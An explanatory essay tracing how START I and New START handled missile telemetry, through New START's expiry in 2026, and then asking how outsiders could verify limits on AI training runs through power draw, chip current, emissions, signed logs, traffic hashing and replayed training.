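In the 1970s, Soviet negotiators had argued that they should be free to encrypt data on accuracy. The exceptions partly granted this, because a country could sometimes hide how its re-entry vehicles behaved after release. But the post-boost vehicle's movements also affect accuracy, and the other side could now see its accelerations. Both countries evidently accepted this. By 1991 they were giving up a good deal of other secrecy too, since the treaty also let each side inspect the other's deployed missiles to count their re-entry vehicles.

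### Checking the tape against the broadcast

Requiring a readable broadcast as well as a tape gave the recipient an independent way to check the tape, which a country that wanted to hide a violation could alter before handing it over. If the United States could have trusted the Soviet Union to hand over complete, unaltered recordings, it would have had little need to intercept the signal.

Suppose a listening post first picks up a missile's signal 143 seconds after launch, as Behshahr would have in the earlier example. The tape covers the entire flight. An analyst lines up the two recordings by their frame markers and compares them from 143 seconds onwards. They should match bit for bit, apart from some noise in the intercept. If they do, the tape is probably genuine, and the analyst can put more trust in the part that the post missed.

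The unheard part of the telemetry must also be consistent with the rest of the flight. In the same example, the second stage ignites at 105 seconds. If someone altered the tape to raise the acceleration by 1 m/s² from then until 143 seconds, the missile would appear to be going 38 m/s faster at 143 seconds than it was. A radar that tracked the missile from that point on could detect the discrepancy. A careful forger could cancel the error by lowering the recorded acceleration of the first stage, so the check makes forgery harder but isn't conclusive.

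The forger also doesn't know exactly what the other side has recorded. If there is an even chance on each test that a ship, aircraft or satellite picked up the altered portion, the chance of getting away with it five times is

$$0.5^5 \approx 3 \text{ per cent}$$

This works only if coverage varies from test to test. If no American sensor ever received the first 143 seconds, and the Soviets knew that, repeating the forgery would carry no extra risk.

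The official analysis of the protocol applies the same logic to capsules, which are the hardest case because their contents are not broadcast during the plasma phase, when the re-entry vehicle's radio signals are blocked. When possible, the vehicle had to broadcast its measurements before and after this blackout, and afterward retransmit some of the measurements it had made during the blackout. The analysis explains that these broadcasts help the monitoring side verify that the tapes are authentic.

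Under the treaty, each country also gave notice of its flight tests, and according to the commentary, these notices included information to help the other side collect the telemetry. Senator Glenn had wanted such notice in 1979.

American analysts could privately compare the tapes Moscow supplied with their own intercepts, so a match revealed nothing about American antennas. The United States could also safely complain about a gap or a burst of noise, since either is visible on the tape itself. But it could not accuse Moscow of altering a particular measurement without revealing that it had intercepted the original.

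### Why New START kept only a few recordings

START I expired on 5 December 2009, after fifteen years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Negotiators were still working on its successor, and telemetry was one of the issues delaying them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that favoured the new treaty, reported that Russia no longer wanted to share its telemetry. Russia was developing new missiles and the United States was not, so requiring both to share telemetry would have revealed much more about Russian weapons than American ones. But some senators wanted to keep the exchange.

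Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START on 8 April 2010, and the Senate approved it that December by 71 votes to 26. The treaty kept the telemetry exchange but made it much smaller.

| | START I (1994–2009) | New START (2011–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Launches in the exchange | Every ICBM and SLBM flight test | An agreed equal number from each side, at most five a year |
| Who picks them | No choice, since all tests count | The country that conducted the launches |
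| Encryption | Banned, with limited exceptions | Banned only on launches that the testing country may offer for exchange |
| Limits that telemetry helps to check | Throw-weight, number of re-entry vehicles, new types of missile | None, according to the State Department |

The State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation argued in *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), a fact sheet released the day the treaty was signed, that New START did not restrict new types of missile, so nobody had to measure launch-weight or throw-weight to tell a new missile from an old one. The fact sheet describes the remaining exchange as a way to promote "openness and transparency". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defended the reduced exchange on the same grounds, citing Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association for the view that verification should fit the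 limits of the new treaty, not those of one negotiated in the 1980s.

Early each year, a joint commission was to agree on how many of the previous year's launches to exchange telemetry for, and each side then chose which of its own launches to include. But according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New START Annex on Telemetry*, a country that might later offer a recording had to announce the frequencies before the launch, and it could not encrypt that telemetry or block access to the signal. A launch notice without frequencies would therefore suggest that the country meant to keep the data to itself.

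Critics thought the exchange was nearly worthless. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* contrasts it with the exchange under START I, which the State Department summarized as providing tapes, interpretive data and acceleration profiles "for every test flight". The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, complained that the two sides had agreed on only one exchange for launches in 2011. It predicted that Russia would hand over data on its ageing missiles and encrypt the telemetry from tests of its new ones.

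The prediction was reasonable, and raising the number of recordings would not have solved the problem. Suppose that Russia conducts ten launches in a year, six of old missiles and four of new ones. It can supply five recordings without including a single new missile. If the United States had the right to pick five launches at random, the chance of getting at least one new missile would be

$$1 - \frac{\binom{6}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}} = 1 - \frac{6}{252} \approx 98 \text{ per cent}$$

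Even one recording chosen at random would give a 40 per cent chance, but Russia would then have had to leave all ten tests unencrypted, which is roughly what it had been trying to avoid.

The administration was right that it could verify the treaty without telemetry. New START capped each side at 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and inspectors could check those numbers on the ground. Critics had a better argument when they said the United States would learn less about the throw-weight of Russian missiles. Throw-weight indicates how many more warheads a missile could carry if the limits ever ended, so it matters to military planners whether or not a treaty restricts it. But this is mainly an objection to the treaty's lack of throw-weight limits, which more telemetry would not have fixed.

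The treaty allowed up to 55 recordings from each side for launches from 2011 to 2021. At the rate The Daily Signal reported for 2011, each country would have provided only eleven.

### Suspension, expiry and the present position

On-site inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), he objected to American inspections of Russian nuclear sites while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Moscow promised to respect the treaty's caps on warheads, but this did not cover sharing telemetry from missile tests. In June the United States announced that it would withhold its own telemetry in response.

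Putin later offered to observe New START's limits for a year after it expired if Washington did the same. Donald Trump did not take up the offer, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. Trump called it "badly negotiated" and said he wanted a modernised treaty, which he thought should include China.

Lewis and Stein (2026), in the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to WSOC-TV's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start soon*. If there was a deal, it reportedly concerned the treaty's limits and not its exchange of data.

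In February, both sides said that talks should begin soon. In August, six months after the expiry, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that no dialogue was under way. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Peskov was still saying at the end of September that talks should have started "yesterday".

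Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing the risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also gave no time frame for the dialogue, according to the news report *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A three-way agreement would also be harder to reach. According to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each.

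As of December 2026, neither the United States nor Russia appears to have any treaty duty to broadcast telemetry, leave it unencrypted or hand over recordings. New START's provisions on national technical means lapsed along with its telemetry exchange.

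## Does an AI training run give off a signal that outsiders can intercept?

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would limit the largest training runs or require companies to report them. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and for the most advanced models it uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A government that wanted to check such a limit from outside would have to find a signal that the training gives off, as American listeners did with Soviet missile tests in the 1950s.

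A training run does not broadcast anything like missile telemetry. It does have physical side effects, such as heat, electricity use and radio noise, and researchers have recently begun to measure how much outsiders can learn from them.

### How a training run differs from a missile test

Missile engineers used radio because their missile flew away and crashed, whereas the chips in a training run stay in a building. Engineers monitor the model's error on its training data, the amount of text processed, and the temperature of the chips, but these readings travel along cables to a computer on the same site or over an encrypted link to an office elsewhere. An outsider could get them by breaking into a computer or recruiting an employee, but not with an antenna on a mountain in a third country.

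Encryption is also a bigger obstacle with AI training than it was with missile tests in the 1970s, when analysts still had older, unencrypted recordings of Soviet telemetry. AI companies routinely encrypt their links, so outsiders have no such archive.

The readings would be very useful if an outsider could get them. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations in a training run is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

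where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 33 trillion tokens needs about $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. To weigh a missile, analysts had to combine an acceleration trace with guesses about its fuel and tanks. With a company's training log, they would only have to multiply.

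A training run is easier for outsiders to observe than a missile test in one respect, its location. American ships had to sail to a patch of ocean and find a signal within minutes, whereas a data centre stays in place and a large training run lasts long enough to observe without hurry. However, missile tests took place at known ranges, often with some warning, while nothing outside a data centre shows which model it is training or when the run began. A company can also rent chips at someone else's site or split a run between several sites.

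AI chips have built-in gauges for power, temperature and clock speed, and engineers call the readings telemetry. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that software under the operator's control reads these gauges. An operator could therefore make up readings or replay those from an innocent job. It could give these to an inspector and keep the accurate ones for itself, whereas an eavesdropper on a missile test received the same broadcast as the missile's own engineers, who needed it to be accurate.

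### Buildings and cooling equipment

Satellites can find large data centres in roughly the way they found missile silos. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a large site needs a lot of equipment to remove it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the huge chillers are hard to hide, which makes big sites fairly easy to find.

As of November, the largest AI data centre tracked by the research organisation Epoch AI was the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of capacity for computing equipment (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). Colossus 2 had about 946 MW and OpenAI's site at Abilene about 824 MW. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

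When Epoch knows which chips a site has and how many, it multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip. Otherwise it often has to estimate power from the visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable. It also uses building permits, company announcements and sometimes drone or thermal images. Its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. For New Carlisle, that means a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW. This is precise enough to tell a giant site from a medium-sized one, but much less precise than the 5 per cent that mattered in SALT II.

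These estimates also describe how much power a site could draw, but the site may be running below capacity or doing many jobs at once. Epoch AI finds sites below 100 MW harder to spot. Most of the sites it tracks are in the United States, where permits and company statements provide additional evidence. A government hiding a site would publish neither, and could place its cooling equipment out of view. The method can still work abroad, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger data centre in China.

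Estimates also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A Soviet missile field took years to build, so photographs of one stayed useful for longer.

### A rhythm in the electricity supply

Electricity use comes closest to revealing what the chips are doing. Training proceeds in short cycles, in which each chip processes its own portion of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange their results, and none can start the next cycle until the exchange is finished. A chip draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and can drop close to its idle power during the exchange. Because all the chips do this together, the whole site's power demand rises and falls.

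*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) shows these power swings in readings from a real, large training job. Most of the variation was at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. The paper warns that the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts in the biggest jobs. It comes from Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip maker NVIDIA, which want to stop the swings from damaging the electricity grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, in which power use across the data centre fluctuated by tens of megawatts.

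NVIDIA warns that other customers on the grid can experience sudden changes in a data centre's demand as spikes or sags in voltage. In that sense the grid carries a faint signal out of the building, somewhat as the air carried missile telemetry. But an outsider would need much more than an occasional sag to recognise a training run. Other equipment causes oscillations too. Choukse and colleagues describe one in January 2019 that came from a faulty power-station unit in Florida and had a driving force of about 200 MW. A data centre with its own generators might put no signal on the grid.

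Ordinary electricity records are too slow to show the rhythm. Choukse and colleagues write that utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. If a meter averages over a time $\tau$, the fraction of a swing at frequency $f$ that survives is

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f\tau)}{\pi f\tau}\right|$$

If power draw swings in a cycle of about one second, averaging the readings over half a second preserves 64 per cent of the swing. Averaging over five minutes leaves at most about 0.1 per cent, so a 40 MW swing shrinks to 42 kW or less. An outsider therefore needs to be able to install a fast meter.

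### Recognising training from a site's power use

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked what such a meter could detect on a site's main supply. They simulated five-minute power records from a data centre whose operator claims to run only inference (using a finished model to answer requests). In some of the records, the operator was secretly training a model.

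The difficulty is that the rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so looking for a single fixed frequency often fails. Kimpson and colleagues instead divided each record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame $j$ and frequency band $k$, they calculated $L_j(k)$, the logarithm of how far the signal in that band rises above the typical level. Then they searched for the sequence of bands with the highest score:

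$$V = \frac{1}{36}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{36} L_j(k_j) - \sum_{j=2}^{36} |k_j - k_{j-1}|\right]$$

The second sum subtracts a point for every 0.0625 Hz that the frequency moves between neighbouring frames. Training scores well because one frequency keeps standing out and changes only slowly. Inference can fluctuate just as strongly, but the mix of requests keeps changing, so in the simulation no frequency stands out for long.

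The method detected at least 96 per cent of the training records, with false alarms on 1 per cent of the non-training records. It needed a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. A search for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 per cent when the rhythm drifted by 0.4 Hz.

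At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute period, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from a whole day, which reduced false alarms to about one innocent site in a thousand.

The main weakness is that the data are simulated. The training part follows a published model based on real measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference part themselves and have not checked it against recordings from a real site. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, false alarms will be more common. They list several things that could be mistaken for training, including large batches of inference and the power controls built into the chips. An alarm would therefore be a reason to ask questions, but not proof of training.

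### What hides the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways in which an operator might disguise training. Only varying the amount of work from cycle to cycle did much to hide it from their method. The strongest version hid training in 73 per cent of the five-minute records, although the day-long test still caught 87 per cent of such runs. In an experiment with a very small model, training with this version took 93 per cent more computation to reach the same quality. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

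Scher and Thiergart were more pessimistic about the large jumps in power use that occur when a run starts or saves its progress. They thought an operator could probably disguise these jumps at little cost, for example by adding servers to the job slowly.

A battery is a simpler way to hide the rhythm, and Kimpson and colleagues did not model it. The battery charges while the chips exchange results and discharges while they calculate, so the meter sees a steady load. It doesn't have to store much energy. Suppose that a site's demand swings by 40 MW, spending half of each second above its average and half below. The battery then has to supply 20 MW for half a second:

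$$20\ \text{MW} \times 0.5\ \text{s} = 10\ \text{MJ} \approx 2.8\ \text{kWh}$$

This is far less energy than an electric car battery holds. The expense comes from delivering it at 20 MW and repeating the cycle about 7.8 million times in a 90-day run, which wears out the equipment.

Companies may buy this equipment anyway. Choukse and colleagues recommend protecting the grid by combining energy storage in every server rack with smoothing by the chips themselves. NVIDIA's GB200 chips can keep their power use above a floor set as high as 90 per cent of their rated power. Choukse and colleagues estimated that a floor this high would add 10.5 per cent to the energy use of the job they recorded. It would still leave swings of about a fifth of the chips' rated power.

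Smoothing by the chips would probably not be enough to hide a run. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, removing half of the swing near the cycle's frequency hardly affected detection. Energy storage could completely hide the rhythm from a meter at the fence. A meter between the storage and the chips would still detect it, but the operator would have to let someone install that meter.

A flat power record is therefore harder to interpret than encrypted telemetry, which a listener could at least recognise as encrypted. A steady load might mean that a company is hiding a training run, that it isn't training anything, or that its electricity supplier required it to install batteries.

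### Measurements close to the chips

The most convincing measurements of AI workloads come from a probe clamped to a chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the current to a single NVIDIA H200 chip in 930 five-second samples, covering 17 AI models and 25 other tasks. Their classifier distinguished between training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because it includes a brief step, absent from inference, in which the chip updates the model's parameters.

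They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, testing the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It recognised at least 99 per cent of the samples for three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent for the hardest one, which an additional test for the update step raised to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. These results are stronger evidence than the simulation because they are real measurements, but they come from one chip in a laboratory. An inspector would have to attach probes inside the data centre and keep the operator from tampering with them.

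Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach on the same type of chip. He recorded the permitted work in advance and looked for anything that did not match it, rather than teaching a detector to recognise training. In 23.4 hours of recordings, this method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the samples of forbidden training, including disguised training. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training he had hidden among permitted work, usually within a few seconds.

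The method depends heavily on the quality of the first recording. If the recording leaves out some of the permitted work, the inspector may get constant false alarms, but will at least notice the problem. The greater danger is that the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 he used to set the alarm level, the detector missed one kind of hidden training entirely and raised no extra alarms to warn the inspector.

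Chips also emit radio waves, which an outsider can in principle receive without touching anything. In 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues reported that they could work out the structure of an AI model from a chip's emissions, received several metres away. An outsider can learn something about the model's design from its structure, but not how much training it has had.

Several metres is still very close. In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so at 500 metres it is 10,000 times weaker than at 5. A data centre's walls weaken it further, and the emissions of thousands of chips overlap. Shielding would help block what remains. AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*, says that the researchers proposed countermeasures. For now, the technique looks more like a way for a spy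 inside or next to a building to steal designs than a way to monitor a country's training runs from abroad.

Microphones and thermal cameras are even less certain to work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) lists both as sensors that could be placed beside the racks, but tests only power. Noise and heat from the cooling system probably show that a site is busy, but they change too slowly, or come from too many sources at once, to make it obvious what the chips are computing.

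### Traffic between sites

A training run split between two sites comes closer than most to giving off a signal, because the company has to send data between the sites. The data normally travel through optical fibre, and the company can encrypt them. An outsider who taps the fibre, or has the cooperation of the network's owner, would still see how much data passes and when.

The amount could be striking. Suppose that two sites exchange an update of two bytes for each of a trillion parameters every ten seconds. That is 2 terabytes per exchange in each direction, or

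$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12} \times 8\ \text{bits}}{10\ \text{s}} = 1.6\ \text{terabits per second}$$

Regular bursts of this size would strongly suggest training, since inference doesn't require sites to exchange updates. But copying large files also produces heavy traffic. The company could compress the updates, exchange them less often, or fill the gaps with meaningless data to keep the link busy. A run at a single site produces none of this traffic. Scher and Thiergart warn that progress in distributed training may undermine methods that rely on the tight links between chips.

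### Estimating computation from power

An outsider who knows a site's power use can estimate how many operations it performed. The calculation is

$$C = \frac{P}{p} \times R \times u \times T$$

where $P$ is the site's power use and $p$ is the power per chip, so $P/p$ is the number of chips. $R$ is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second, $u$ is the share of that maximum it achieves, and $T$ is the length of the run.

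Suppose that a site uses 100 MW for 90 days. Each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. It can perform $10^{15}$ operations a second and achieves 35 per cent of this. There are then about 71,400 chips, and the run lasts 7.78 million seconds:

$$C \approx 71{,}400 \times 10^{15} \times 0.35 \times 7.78 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{26}$$

This is about twice the threshold in an American executive order that, as Kimpson and colleagues note, temporarily required companies to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. But the outsider had to guess several of the numbers. The table shows the result of changing them one at a time and then all together.

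| Change in the assumptions | Estimated operations |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Chips achieve 25 or 45 per cent of their maximum | 1.4 or 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| True power is lower or higher by a factor of 1.4 | 1.4 or 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Half of the site does other work | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Chips use a less precise number format that doubles their speed | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Newer chips: 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 2 kilowatts each | 3.4 × 10²⁶ |
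| All the low assumptions together | 0.5 × 10²⁶ |
| All the high assumptions together | 12 × 10²⁶ |

The highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest. The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so an error of about a factor of two either way is more realistic. Even with that smaller error, the outsider could not be sure that this run had crossed the threshold. A run ten times larger would be much easier to judge.

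Knowing the type and number of chips would remove part of the error. A perfect power meter would remove another part, but only a limited one, because the energy used per operation varies. In their study of covert computing, Kimpson and colleagues ran the same kind of calculation on an older NVIDIA chip, the A100, with different number formats and values. The energy used per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because of the number format. With a standard 16-bit format, it still varied by a factor of two, mainly because some numbers take less energy to multiply than others.

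An operator can exploit this by declaring some permitted work, running it using as little energy as possible, and putting the energy saved into hidden work. The meter then shows a total that the permitted work alone could have used. Kimpson and colleagues expressed the hidden work as a share of everything the machine could have computed in the declared format. This share can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. By their most cautious calculation, a power meter could not rule out a share of 1.16. They also constructed a schedule that hid a share of 0.41.

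If the same share applied to the 100 MW site, where the chips could perform at most $5.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 90 days, the operator could hide

$$0.41 \times 5.6 \times 10^{26} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{26}$$

operations. That is more than the whole training run in the example. Newer chips may behave differently, so the exact figure means little, but it suggests that total energy is a weak check on an operator who is trying to cheat. The share fell to 0.059 in the most favourable case, in which the verifier had a good deal of extra information and could repeat the declared work under the same conditions. That would still leave room for about $3 \times 10^{25}$ hidden operations.

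### Why power does not identify the work or the model

A site that draws 100 MW for 90 days consumes 216 gigawatt-hours whether it is training one model, training twenty, answering questions from the public or simulating the weather. The way its power use varies over time can help distinguish these activities, but some training may not show the expected pattern. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. While it produces the answers, the chips do much the same work as in inference. The recordings by Kimpson and by Gargiulo and Kulp cover more conventional training, so they are a poor guide to how well a detector would identify reinforcement learning.

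Even a reliable estimate of the number of operations would not show what the model can do. Newton's laws relate a missile's acceleration to its mass, and so to its throw-weight, but a model's abilities depend on its design, data and training method as well as the amount of computation. A failed run can use as much electricity as a successful one, and a better method can produce the same model with less.

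In their facility-meter study, Kimpson and colleagues trained the same type of model twice on the same 400 million tokens in the same order, once normally and once with a disguised schedule that varied the amount of work per cycle. Normal training reached the disguised run's final quality after only about 109 million tokens. The two full runs processed the same data at about the same speed, so their electricity use should have been nearly identical.

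## Could an AI agreement require such a signal or forbid hiding it?

Electricity use does not identify which model a company is training, so an agreement to limit AI would need other evidence. It could borrow from three kinds of rule in the missile treaties. The 1972 agreements banned deliberate concealment, SALT II banned encryption that impeded verification, and START I required each country to broadcast its missile-test data and hand over recordings. The United States and China have no agreement limiting training runs, so applying any of these rules to AI is still hypothetical.

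*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into parts. Verifiers have to check that the declared work at data centres is what the operator claims and that it follows the rules. They also have to check that there is no undeclared work at known or secret data centres.

A country that wants to cheat will do so where the checks are weakest. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false training records but find only 30 per cent of secret data centres, the country will build a secret data centre and have a 30 per cent chance of getting caught.

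### A ban on hiding data centres

An AI version of the 1972 rule would forbid each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding data centres from them. It would ban camouflage over cooling equipment, for example.

How useful this is depends on the size of the data centres an agreement would need to cover. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, as in the earlier example, 5,000 chips draw only 7 MW, and Epoch AI already has trouble finding sites below 100 MW. An operator could stay below that size without hiding anything. But Baker and colleagues add that it may be practical to regulate only much larger operations, with hundreds of thousands of chips. Even 100,000 chips would draw 140 MW, which is much easier to spot.

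Concealment is also harder to recognise at a data centre than at a missile silo. A site that cools its chips with river water, or sells its waste heat to nearby homes, needs fewer of the chillers that analysts look for. An operator might put a site underground to protect it from attack. The 1972 agreements exempted existing construction practices, and a similar exemption for data centres would cover many such design choices.

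Requiring each country to declare every AI data centre above a certain size would be simpler. An undeclared site would then be a violation whatever it looked like or was computing, so nobody would have to prove a motive. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation.

Another limitation of the 1972 rule, that it protected only monitoring consistent with international law, matters more for AI than it did for missiles. A treaty would probably not protect a break-in to read a company's training log, or treat a company as a violator for fixing a security flaw. Such a ban would therefore protect satellite photography of buildings but not the intelligence that best shows what goes on inside them.

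### Encryption and batteries with innocent uses

A rule modelled on SALT II might let each side encrypt its data and smooth its power use, except where this impeded verification. The Soviet Union and the United States disagreed about what the treaty meant by "deliberate" and "impedes", and both terms would be harder to apply to AI.

AI companies encrypt their links to protect users' data and their models' weights (another name for the parameters). The weights are especially sensitive because anyone who copies them has the model, whereas an eavesdropper can't build a missile from its pressure readings.

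If "deliberate" refers to purpose, a company can always say, usually truthfully, that it encrypts for security. If the word covers any conscious choice to encrypt, almost every AI company could be in violation on the first day. A total ban on encryption would have spared the United States Rowny's "Catch 22", but for AI it would be reckless because it would make the most dangerous models easier to steal. The other government in the treaty would be among the more likely to steal them.

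Power smoothing raises the same difficulty, because batteries that protect the grid also hide the power swings that training produces. Suppose a utility tells a data centre to keep its swings below 10 MW, and the operator installs batteries that cut them from 40 MW to 1 MW. An outsider with a power meter couldn't tell whether the operator was concealing training, had bought a standard model, or wanted spare capacity because batteries wear out.

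The agreement could avoid the question of motive by allowing the batteries and requiring a meter between them and the chips. It could also allow encryption but require the company to keep the keys, so that it could later decrypt whatever an inspector selected. These rules would require the operator to produce a signal, as START I did, instead of forbidding it to hide one.

### Logs signed by the chips

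One way to produce trustworthy records is to have the chips make them. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks that its software is an approved version. During the training run, the chip logs which program it is running and, at intervals, a hash of the model. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

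The chip then signs the log with its key. An inspector with the matching public key can confirm that the log came from that chip and that nobody has altered it since. The company can hand over the hashes without revealing the model.

If the chip works as its maker claims, the log shows what that chip ran, but not what ran on chips the company didn't declare. Baker and colleagues think such logs could eventually give the most detailed view of what AI chips do. Some of the necessary features are already common, because customers want them for ordinary computer security.

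But those features protect a customer who trusts the manufacturer, and a rival government would not. A manufacturer could keep copies of the keys or build in a way around the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found no single technique is enough to rule out such tampering by a highly capable adversary. A software update could not repair the tampered hardware either.

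The problem may grow as China relies more on its own chips, because Washington would then have to trust logs signed by Chinese-made chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as it tried to build up its own industry.

### Recording the traffic

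Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that neither side has to trust completely. It sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and works as follows:

1. The company decrypts incoming traffic, which then passes through the device. Outgoing traffic passes through it before the company encrypts it.
2. The device rewrites details that could carry a hidden message, such as port numbers and the exact timing of each packet. Where it needs random numbers, the two sides generate them jointly, so neither can choose them.
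3. The device hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspecting side.
4. An optical splitter gives the company a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaking out.
5. The company stores the original data. The inspectors later pick some of the hashes, and the company has to supply the matching data to a secure facility that checks them without showing them to the inspectors.

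If the company encrypts its internal links as well, the device hashes the encrypted traffic and the company stores the keys.

Sending a hash of the data as they cross the cable would let the other side verify that the company later supplies the same data. Under START I, a country had weeks to alter a tape before handing it over, whereas a hash would reach the other side almost at once.

The inspectors don't have to check everything. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false and they check $k$ at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

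$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting a company that falsifies one record in a thousand, regardless of the total number of records. The same number of checks would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of detecting one false record in a million. Sampling is therefore good at catching routine cheating but would probably miss a single forbidden request.

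The device is meant to stop a company from getting the results of secret training out of the data centre, though it doesn't stop the training itself. How well this works depends on the size of the results. Suppose a company finds a way to smuggle 1,000 bits a second past the device. Smuggling out a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take about 500 years. A megabyte of text, about as much as two novels, would take just over two hours. The device could therefore keep a secret model inside the data centre, but it might not keep the model's best ideas from getting out.

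Storage would also be a burden. A single 100-gigabit-per-second link, a typical size at the edge of a data centre, carries about 1.1 petabytes a day at full capacity, and the company would have to keep the contents for as long as the agreement requires. Someone would also have to watch the site for cables or radio links that bypass the device.

This is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Baker and colleagues also discuss tapping the links between chips inside a data centre to observe the training itself. The strongest versions would require new hardware next to the chips.

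### Repeating part of a training run

A third proposal is to check a company's training records by repeating some of the training. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is an early statement of this approach, and later work has developed it.

The company saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and training data it used in between. It immediately gives the inspectors a hash of each copy. After the run, the inspectors choose some of the intervals at random. A computing cluster that both sides trust loads the model from the start of each chosen interval, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved copy.

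Suppose a company divides a 90-day run into 1,000 intervals of about two hours each and falsifies 5 per cent of them. If the inspectors repeat 60, they have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false interval. This takes 6 per cent of the original computation, so a trusted cluster a tenth the size of the original would need 54 days, which is slow but not unreasonable. If the company falsified only 1 per cent of the intervals, the inspectors would have to repeat nearly 300 for the same chance, which would take the cluster about nine months.

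A match shows that the declared code and data lead from one saved copy to the next. The trusted cluster would still have to check separately whether the data were acceptable.

The comparison is also inexact. Because chips round their results, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. These differences can grow over millions of steps, so the inspectors have to accept results that are close but not identical. A dishonest company can try to hide changes within that tolerance. It might also invent data that lead to a model it trained in some other way. Baker and colleagues list tests for such forgeries as an unsolved research problem. Someone would also have to build the trusted clusters.

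### What replaces the intercepted broadcast?

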